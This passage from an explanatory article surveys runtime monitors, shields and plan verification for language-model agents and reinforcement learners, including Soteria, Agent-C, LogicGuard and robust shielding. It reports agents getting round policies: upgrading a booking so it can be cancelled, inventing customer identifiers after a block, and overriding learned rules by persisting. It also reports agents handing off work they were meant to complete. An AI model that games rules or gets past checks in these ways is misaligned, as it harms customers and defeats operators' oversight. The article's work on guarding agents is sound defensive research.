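for every Cancel call c there is a NoFlown call c′ with c′ ≺ c, reservation(c′) = reservation(c) and result(c′) = true

Here c′ ≺ c means c′ came before c. Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition its inputs must meet and a postcondition its result will meet.

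The planner writes its plan as a guarded transition system before it calls any tool. The states are stages of the task and the transitions are tool calls. Transitions can have guards, as in a timed game automaton, but here a guard is a condition on the data collected so far, so the plan can branch on what the agent learns.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the policy also requires that the booking be no more than 24 hours old. The planner's first plan looks up the reservation and computes the hours since booking. It cancels the reservation if the result is at most 24 and otherwise ends without cancelling. The plan omits the required check for flown flights.

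Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. For each state s, it computes a formula Σ(s) that summarises what must be true whenever the plan reaches s, based on the guards and postconditions along the way. Dafny then checks three things:

- **Contracts.** If a transition with guard g calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
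- **Progress.** Σ(s) must imply that at least one of the guards leading out of s is true. The guards "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the second were "more than 48 hours", the plan would get stuck on a booking made 30 hours ago. Dafny also looks for states that the plan can never reach.
- **Policy.** The translation adds a log of tool calls that exists only for the proof. Every policy formula must hold for this log wherever the plan can end. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a Cancel call but no NoFlown call, so the proof fails.

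Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner, which adds the missing check and resubmits the plan, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent executes the one that came closest and relies on a runtime monitor to prevent violations. Because this is guess and check with a language model proposing the plans, failing on every retry doesn't show that no correct plan exists. A complete synthesis algorithm could determine whether one exists for a finite model.

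Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding. The planner can use each one as if it were a single tool. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with the library and in 38 of 60 without it.

### When the agent leaves the plan

A verified plan guarantees nothing if the agent doesn't follow it, and the language model that carries out the plan can call any tool at any time. The monitor therefore checks each call before the tool runs. It adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and tests whether the longer record would break a rule.

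Suppose the model looks up the reservation and then immediately tries to cancel it. The record would contain a Cancel call with no earlier NoFlown call, so the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call. The model also receives the verified plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps. It calls NoFlown, gets "true", and later tries the cancellation again, and the monitor allows it. The flowchart shrinks as results arrive. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to a cancellation disappears.

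Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls that come next in the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan doesn't contain it. The ordinary monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule. He and colleagues intend strict mode for tasks where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

### Does the agent lose any useful work?

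He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off". They tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The tasks were 50 airline and 114 shop conversations with simulated customers, and 43 jobs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls, mostly involving files and documents. Soteria committed no violations. Its success rate, the share of tasks completed without a violation, was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

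| Tasks | No controller: completed, violations included | No controller: success | Best alternative: success | Soteria: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The airline and shop results support the conclusion, but the Toolathlon results don't. On the airline and shop tasks, the agent completed more with Soteria than with no controller, even counting those it completed by breaking rules. On Toolathlon, it completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a controller, 5 of them without a violation, and 8 with Soteria. An operator who cares about every rule would count that as a gain of three tasks, while one who considers the violations harmless would count it as a loss of five. Operators could reasonably disagree, because many of the violations were of rules such as "after writing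 a file, read it again to check it". When other models were used, the number of completed tasks fell from 7 to 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed at 5 with GPT-5.4-mini and rose from 6 to 7 with Gemini 3 Flash.

The large gains in the shop came from helping a planner that was performing poorly. Without a controller, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made a change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, it made the change in all of them, because the plan specified which call to make.

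To find out which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With Dafny checks | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

In an experiment by He and colleagues, verifying the plan raised success by one task in 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and by none for Gemini. The monitor contributed most of the improvement. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the final result depends on a verified plan.

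Most of the results come from a single run, but He et al. repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a simpler monitor. The confidence intervals overlap, so in this test Soteria clearly reduced violations but did not clearly complete more tasks.

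Soteria is expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a controller, and planning typically added 2.7 seconds to each reply. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which saved the agent many wasted steps, and the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What 100% conformance measures

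He et al. count violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. Since a blocked call never reaches the tool, the result of zero violations is largely expected. The result is more informative for rules that require a follow-up, such as reading a file after writing it, because no monitor can enforce these by blocking calls.

The score can't reveal errors in the formulas. He and colleagues corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results, but any errors they overlooked would not show up as violations.

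One airline task shows how a formula can fail to enforce the policy it encodes. An agent without a controller upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their published cancellation formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, or one of the other grounds for cancelling. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, and checked for flown flights would satisfy the formula.

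The formulas can also count a violation when no harm occurred. If an agent sees from the reservation that all the flights are in the future and cancels without calling NoFlown, it breaks the rule even though its decision is right.

### Filters and synthesised controllers

The monitor in Soteria is a filter that checks whether the next call breaks a rule. It does not check whether the call could lead to a situation in which the agent can no longer avoid breaking one. Synthesis identifies such calls by working backwards from the violations.

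For many office tasks, the two give the same result. If an agent can always stop without breaking a rule, no permitted call can trap it, so a filter that blocks only the violating call is already the most permissive controller. For example, the agent can always obey the rule about checking for flown flights by leaving the reservation unchanged.

The drone can't simply stop, so a filter that tests only the next action isn't enough. It would let the drone leave base with 3 units of charge, even though a headwind on the way out could strand it. Software agents face the same problem when one call creates an obligation. For example, writing a file may oblige an agent to read it again later, which it can't do if it loses access. Soteria checks the plan for such obligations in advance, but its monitor can confirm that the agent has met them only at the end of the task. Some rules also depend on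 the result of a call, and the monitor tests these again after the tool has run, when it is too late to prevent a violation.

AgentSpec is a filter with rules written by people. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to test, and a response, such as blocking the action. According to Dantas and colleagues, a rule takes milliseconds to evaluate, and AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents.

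Agent-C filters function calls while the language model is still writing them. It translates its rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to test whether the unfinished call can still comply. If not, it goes back and makes the model generate a different function name or argument. With models available only through a provider's interface, it has to wait for the complete call and request another if that call breaks the rules. Like a post-shield, it replaces forbidden actions, but with an alternative the planner generates instead of a fixed fallback.

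Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on shop and airline tasks. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5, and neither model broke a rule. Agent-C would be a natural comparison for Soteria, but He and colleagues didn't include it in their evaluation.

Blocking alone can have a much worse effect. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of similar tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents looked for other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers to pass the identity check. The study used different models and rules from the tests of Agent-C and Soteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the low completion rate. But the result fits the view that an agent needs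 a usable alternative after a block, which Agent-C and Soteria both try to provide.

### Rules learned from past mistakes

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use a second language model as a critic that proposes rules after reading the record of a completed run. Each rule has the form

G(s → X a)

where X means "at the next step", s describes a situation, and a allows or forbids an action. In the video game Minecraft, one such rule stops an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another. During later runs, an automaton checks each proposed action against the rules, and the planner has to choose again if an action breaks one.

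With LogicGuard, an agent completed 72% of 100 simulated household tasks, up from 47% without it. Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, which the planner without LogicGuard did not get. In Minecraft, an agent had to gather materials, make tools and mine a diamond. With LogicGuard, it succeeded in all five runs instead of four, and needed about 36 actions on average instead of 46. Only 4.5% of its actions failed, down from 23%.

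These rules mainly prevent wasted effort. Gokhale and colleagues allow experts to add fixed safety rules, but they tested LogicGuard only with rules from the critic. The system removes a rule if the planner repeatedly tries to break it. This helps when the critic has forbidden something useful, but it would be dangerous for a safety requirement, because the planner could remove the requirement by persisting. LogicGuard is therefore an adaptive filter whose learned rules don't give a lasting guarantee.

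### Leaving the synthesis to a synthesis tool

A language model can also write the input for a synthesis tool, which then chooses the movements. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of machines. The model divides a mission into tasks that run in sequence or in parallel. It also writes requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds exact times and measured quantities to the temporal logic used so far. The tool searches for movements that satisfy the requirements and obey the equations of motion.

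In the paper's example, two trucks must each reach a destination within 20 seconds while staying at least 1 metre apart, and a robotic arm unloads them after they arrive. The language model's first plan runs the unloading in parallel with the driving, which contradicts the model's own requirement that a truck must arrive before the arm unloads it. A consistency check finds the contradiction from the structure of the plan, without simulating any movement.

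The corrected plan still fails. The trucks drive at 1 m/s along the two diagonals of a square with 10-metre sides, so both reach the centre after about 7 seconds. The synthesis tool reports the conflict, and the language model has to revise the plan. Delaying one truck by 1.5 seconds would be enough, since the trucks would then pass 1.06 metres apart. The later one would arrive after 15.6 seconds.

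With GPT-5, this method produced executions that fulfilled the original request in 87.9% of trials across seven scenarios. The tool outputs a single execution, not a strategy, so it doesn't specify what the trucks should do if one of them is slower than expected. The consistency check compares two texts by the same language model, so it can't detect an error in interpreting the request if both texts contain it.

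The systems differ in how much they compute before the agent acts:

| System | What it checks | What happens after a violation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The next action | Blocks it or gives another set response | Filter |
| Agent-C | The next tool call, if possible while the model writes it | The model generates another call | Filter with replacement |
| LogicGuard | The next action, against learned rules | The planner chooses again | Filter |
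| RoboGuard | The whole plan | Returns the safety specification | Filter for whole plans |
| Soteria | The whole plan, then each call | The planner repairs the plan, or the monitor blocks the call | Plan verification and a filter |
| Dai and colleagues' method | The whole plan and its movements | The planner revises the plan | Synthesis of one execution |

Unlike the classical shield, none of them computes a winning strategy against everything the environment might do. That would require a model of how customers, other people and websites can respond, and nobody has written one for most language-model agents.

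## What happens when the model or the safety rules are wrong?

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only if the world behaves as modelled and the rules express what their author meant. If either condition fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine. The drone that always keeps 2 units for the flight home is safe in any sequence of calm air and headwinds, but a gust that uses 3 units could still bring it down, because no flight in the model uses that much.

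Contradictory rules stop the synthesis, which alerts the designer to the problem. But a consistent formula with the wrong meaning, like the mistranslated shop policies in the previous section, produces a working controller without any warning. The methods below don't detect that kind of error.

### Wrong probabilities

If the drone always takes one extra photo, its risk is the probability of a headwind on the flight home. If headwinds are twice as likely as in the model, a policy certified at 0.10 has a risk of 0.20. Over ten trips, the chance of losing the drone rises from 65% to 89%. If the drone takes the extra photo only after a headwind, the policy fails only when there are two headwinds, so its risk quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04. The risk of the policy that keeps 2 units stays at 0, because it depends only on which outcomes are possible.

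An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It stands for every MDP whose probabilities lie within the ranges. A robust shield assumes the worst of them, so the risk of an action becomes

r(s, a) = max over all permitted P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all s′

where V(s) is again the smallest r(s, a) among the available actions.

The ranges usually come from data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability. For n independent observations, the chance that the two differ by η or more is at most 2 · e^(−2nη²). With η = 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, this gives

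n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) = 737.8

The operator needs 738 independent flights to estimate the probability of a headwind to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many flights. Flights on the same few windy days are not independent, so they would provide much less information.

Suppose about 10% of the 738 flights met a headwind. The range for the headwind probability is then 0.05 to 0.15, and a robust shield has to use 0.15 for the flight home. At a threshold of 0.10, it can allow the extra photo on two trips in three. If the true probability is 0.10, the drone's actual risk is about 0.07, and it averages 2.57 photos per trip instead of the 2.9 it could average if the shield used the exact probability.

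In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build such a shield by extending the method in which the planner assigns a risk allowance to each possible next state. These allowances must fit within the current one for every permitted set of probabilities. The researchers prove that any policy the shield allows meets the threshold in every model within the ranges. Under some further conditions, the shield also allows policies that earn almost as much reward as any policy that is safe in all those models.

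The calculated worst-case risk can be higher than the real risk could ever be, because the calculation allows the probabilities to change with every flight. If the drone takes the extra photo only after a calm flight out, the shield combines the lowest chance of a headwind on the way out with the highest on the way back, which gives 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 0.143. If the chance of a headwind is unknown but the same on both flights, the risk can't exceed 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.128.

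Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are narrower than Hoeffding's when an event is rare. For 74 headwinds in 738 flights, the interval for the headwind probability is roughly 0.08 to 0.12, and the drone could take the extra photo on about 80% of trips. But no amount of data can prove that an outcome is impossible. If none of the 738 flights met a 3-unit gust, the probability of one could still be as high as 0.5%. A common remedy is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If an outcome is still unseen after enough observations, it can then be ruled out at the chosen confidence, provided the assumed minimum is correct.

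The experiments used models learned from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the safety threshold when samples were few, though its rewards were often high. The robust shields met the threshold, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true model as the data grew. With too little data on a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the ranges were so wide that no robust shield could be built. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the averages cover three runs, so the measured safety rates are rough and the proof is better evidence.

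### Learning the probabilities during operation

Those samples came from a simulator that the researchers could query in any state. Real drones can't easily make 738 flights home with 1 unit of charge, because about 74 of those flights would end in the loss of a drone.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that estimates transition probabilities while the agent works. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The system counts the outcomes of the agent's actions, and every 1,000 episodes it uses the counts to update an interval for each probability and recompute the shield. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can take it and still keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage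 point of the safest action's.

Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. But a robust shield doesn't distinguish between an action known to be risky and one with little data about its risk. If it blocks an action for lack of data, the agent never collects the data that could show the action is safe.

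This can happen with the drone even though safe data seem plentiful. Every flight with a full battery reveals something about the wind at no risk. But the method estimates each state and action separately, so it can improve its estimate for flying home with 1 unit left only from flights made with 1 unit left, not from those made with 2.

As a workaround, the researchers let the agent occasionally ignore the shield. At each step, with probability 0.05, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. That is about five unshielded choices per 100 steps, so the shield gives no firm guarantee during training. When the agent explored only allowed actions, it tended to settle on the first route the shield accepted, and in two of the five test worlds it missed more rewarding routes.

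Each configuration ran 100 times. In one world, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip. Without a shield, it chose the more rewarding road, earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. The default shield, which looks 100 steps ahead, kept it on the safe road, with no accidents and a reward of 5.12. With a lookahead of 75 steps, the shield changed nothing, and the accident rate was again 40.1%.

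In the second world, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well:

| Shield | Reward | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned during operation | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

At a similar level of risk, having to learn the probabilities cost more than half the reward.

Caution didn't always make the agent safer either. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the estimates for that route became precise. Less familiar routes still had wide intervals, which made them look worse even where they might have been safer, so the robust shield kept the agent on the familiar route. The default estimator also has no statistical guarantee. The version with Hoeffding intervals has one, but it needs more data, and its estimates sometimes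 never became precise enough.

Frequent updates don't reliably fix the problem. In the gravity world, updating every 250 episodes lowered the reward to −2.32, while updating every 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 12.92 and the crash rate to 8.2%. In another world, the more frequent updates led to a higher reward.

### Invariant sets from data

Learning about one state from visits to another requires an assumption about how the two are related. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) assume that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state and action, called features. The weights are unknown but the same everywhere, so each observation helps to estimate them all.

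The method looks for a set of states from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a probabilistic version of the controlled invariant sets used for vehicles. The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety limits and works backwards over the N steps. At each step, it uses regression to estimate the probability that the system stays inside the set, then subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It removes states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats until the set stops shrinking.

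The algorithm kept those states because they looked safe in the data, so errors that make a state look safe are more likely to remain in the result. The result therefore needs a second check. Hashimoto and colleagues collect new, independent observations and use them only to test the finished set. If the set passes, the guarantee holds with the chosen confidence. Every later update also needs new test data. The method requires a small safe set at the start, so that the system can operate while it collects the first observations.

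They tested it on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Each figure counts successes among 30 runs:

| Learning algorithm | Shield | No unsafe step in the whole run | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 9 | 23 |
| DQN | Yes | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA | No | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA | Yes | 30 | 20 |

The shield helped DQN reach the goal more often but made SARSA reach it less often. SARSA may have done worse because the car needs fast, sweeping movements, which the shield restricts near the edge of the safe set. The method uses a grid of 6,000 points to cover the car's two state variables, position and speed. As with other grid methods, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the linear model as a compromise and don't claim that physical systems obey it. If the features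 fit badly, the certificate may not hold for the real system, as with any other inaccurate model.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

More data about known outcomes doesn't help when the environment does something the specification rules out. A strategy synthesised from a GR(1) specification is guaranteed to meet its goals only if the environment satisfies the specification's assumptions. Once an assumption fails, the strategy may have no defined response.

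Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules demand opposite things. Georgescu and colleagues' system then pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

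1. It weakens the assumptions just enough to admit what has happened. For the mine, it drops the assumption that the two never coincide.
2. It checks whether a controller can still meet all the rules. If so, it computes a new shield and the agent carries on.
3. If not, the synthesis tool produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. A learning program uses it to propose weaker rules and repeats this until some controller can meet them.
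4. It computes the new shield from the repaired specification.

In the mine, the pump must now run only if the water is high and there is no methane. The repair keeps the rule against explosions and gives up part of the rule against flooding. Both are safety requirements, so the repair doesn't preserve safety as a whole. Someone also has to decide which rule matters more, and Georgescu and colleagues treat pumping in methane as the greater danger.

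They compared controllers after methane and high water had begun to coincide. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs:

| Controller | Episodes that met the repaired rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a repairable shield | 100% | −765 |

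The repairable shield combined full compliance with nearly the best reward in this table. The fixed controller for the repaired rules was just as compliant but couldn't save money by pumping when electricity was cheap. Two agents trained to keep violations within a limit complied during training, but in only 1% of episodes after the change. Full compliance here means following the weakened rules, so high water that stayed in the mine because of methane doesn't count as a failure.

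Progress requirements need their own assumptions. The designer may require that high water always eventually recedes, but if methane never clears, the pump can never run. Georgescu and colleagues therefore assume that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the system can only warn that a methane-free period is overdue. The shield keeps the goals achievable, but the planner has to pursue them.

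The specification for the submarine game *Seaquest* assumed that a submerged submarine uses 1 unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubled once the supply had fallen to 48. The repair kept the safety rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped two goals of reaching divers. The agent with the repaired shield obeyed the rule in every test episode, while an agent with the original shield broke it in all of them.

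Oxygen consumption doubled early enough for the submarine to surface safely. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps from the maximum depth of 92. At the doubled rate, it uses 46 units of oxygen on the way up and surfaces with 2 left. Had consumption doubled when only 40 units remained, no repair could have saved a submarine at maximum depth. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is always achievable from the current state, but in such a case that would mean weakening the oxygen rule. Only a wider safety margin in the original model protects against changes that come too late to repair.

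### Rules that no controller can meet

Some specifications fail before the agent runs because they are unrealisable, meaning that the environment has a strategy that forces a violation against every controller. Synthesis tools can output that strategy, but it may be a large state machine from which a designer learns little. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short sequence of moves instead in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*.

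In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. Two rules must always hold:

- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

Each rule is easy to meet alone. But if the environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2, the second y must be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2, and there is none. That sequence of inputs fully explains why no controller can guarantee meeting the rules together. Rodríguez and colleagues call the explanation unconditional because it holds whatever the controller does.

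To find such sequences, they copy the rules for k steps and ask a solver whether this formula is true:

∃ x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀ y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ : the rules are violated within k steps

Obligations that fall after the last step count as met. For k = 1 the answer is no, because the controller can still play y = 1 after x = 2. For k = 2 the solver returns 1 and 2.

Sometimes no fixed sequence of moves defeats every controller. Suppose a guard must keep an intruder from entering through either of two doors, but can watch only one each day and must announce which one the evening before. An intruder who follows a fixed schedule might find the chosen door watched every time, but one who hears the announcement can always use the other door. A conditional explanation handles such cases because it lets later moves depend on what the controller has done. The formula then alternates between ∃ and ∀, which makes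 the explanation longer and the search harder.

If the solver finds nothing within k steps, the specification may still fail in a longer game. An explanation identifies the conflict, but the designer still has to resolve it. In the numerical example, letting y take fractional values would defeat this particular sequence.

### When the controller can't see the whole state

So far the controller has always known which state the system is in. Suppose the drone's battery gauge breaks. After a flight out on a full battery, the drone has 4 units left if the air was calm and 3 if it met a headwind, but the controller can't tell which. It has to reason over the set of states the drone might be in, here {3, 4}. After each action, the controller builds a new set of every state the action could have led to from any state in the old set, then removes those that contradict what it has observed since.

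One photo changes the set to {2, 3}, from which the drone can get home in any wind. A second would change it to {1, 2}. With 1 unit, the drone could not get home against a headwind, so the controller must forbid the second photo even though the drone usually has enough charge. A full recharge removes the uncertainty, because the controller then knows that the battery holds 5 units.

An agent that can't tell which of several states it is in needs an action that is safe in all of them. A robot might be in either of two rooms that look identical, one with a hole on the left and the other with a hole on the right. Each room has a safe direction, but no direction is safe in both. The backward computation therefore has to run on sets of states rather than single states, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The drone's 12 states have 4,095, although the algorithm can skip sets that never arise.

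With known probabilities, the controller can also weigh the possible states by how likely they are. After two photos without a gauge, the drone has 1 unit left with probability 0.1 and meets a headwind on the way home with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.01. The table compares the best average number of photos:

| Safety threshold | With a gauge | Without a gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
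| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

If the drone may take no risk, losing the gauge nearly halves the number of photos. At a risk threshold of 0.01, losing it makes no difference, because the best policy takes two photos in either wind without using the reading. A sensor's value to the operator therefore depends on the accepted risk.

A model of this kind is a partially observable MDP. The controller has to track a probability for every state, and it can't list all the possible combinations, as it can with sets of states, because there are infinitely many. Researchers have built shields for such models, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that these shields also need the transition probabilities that matter for safety.
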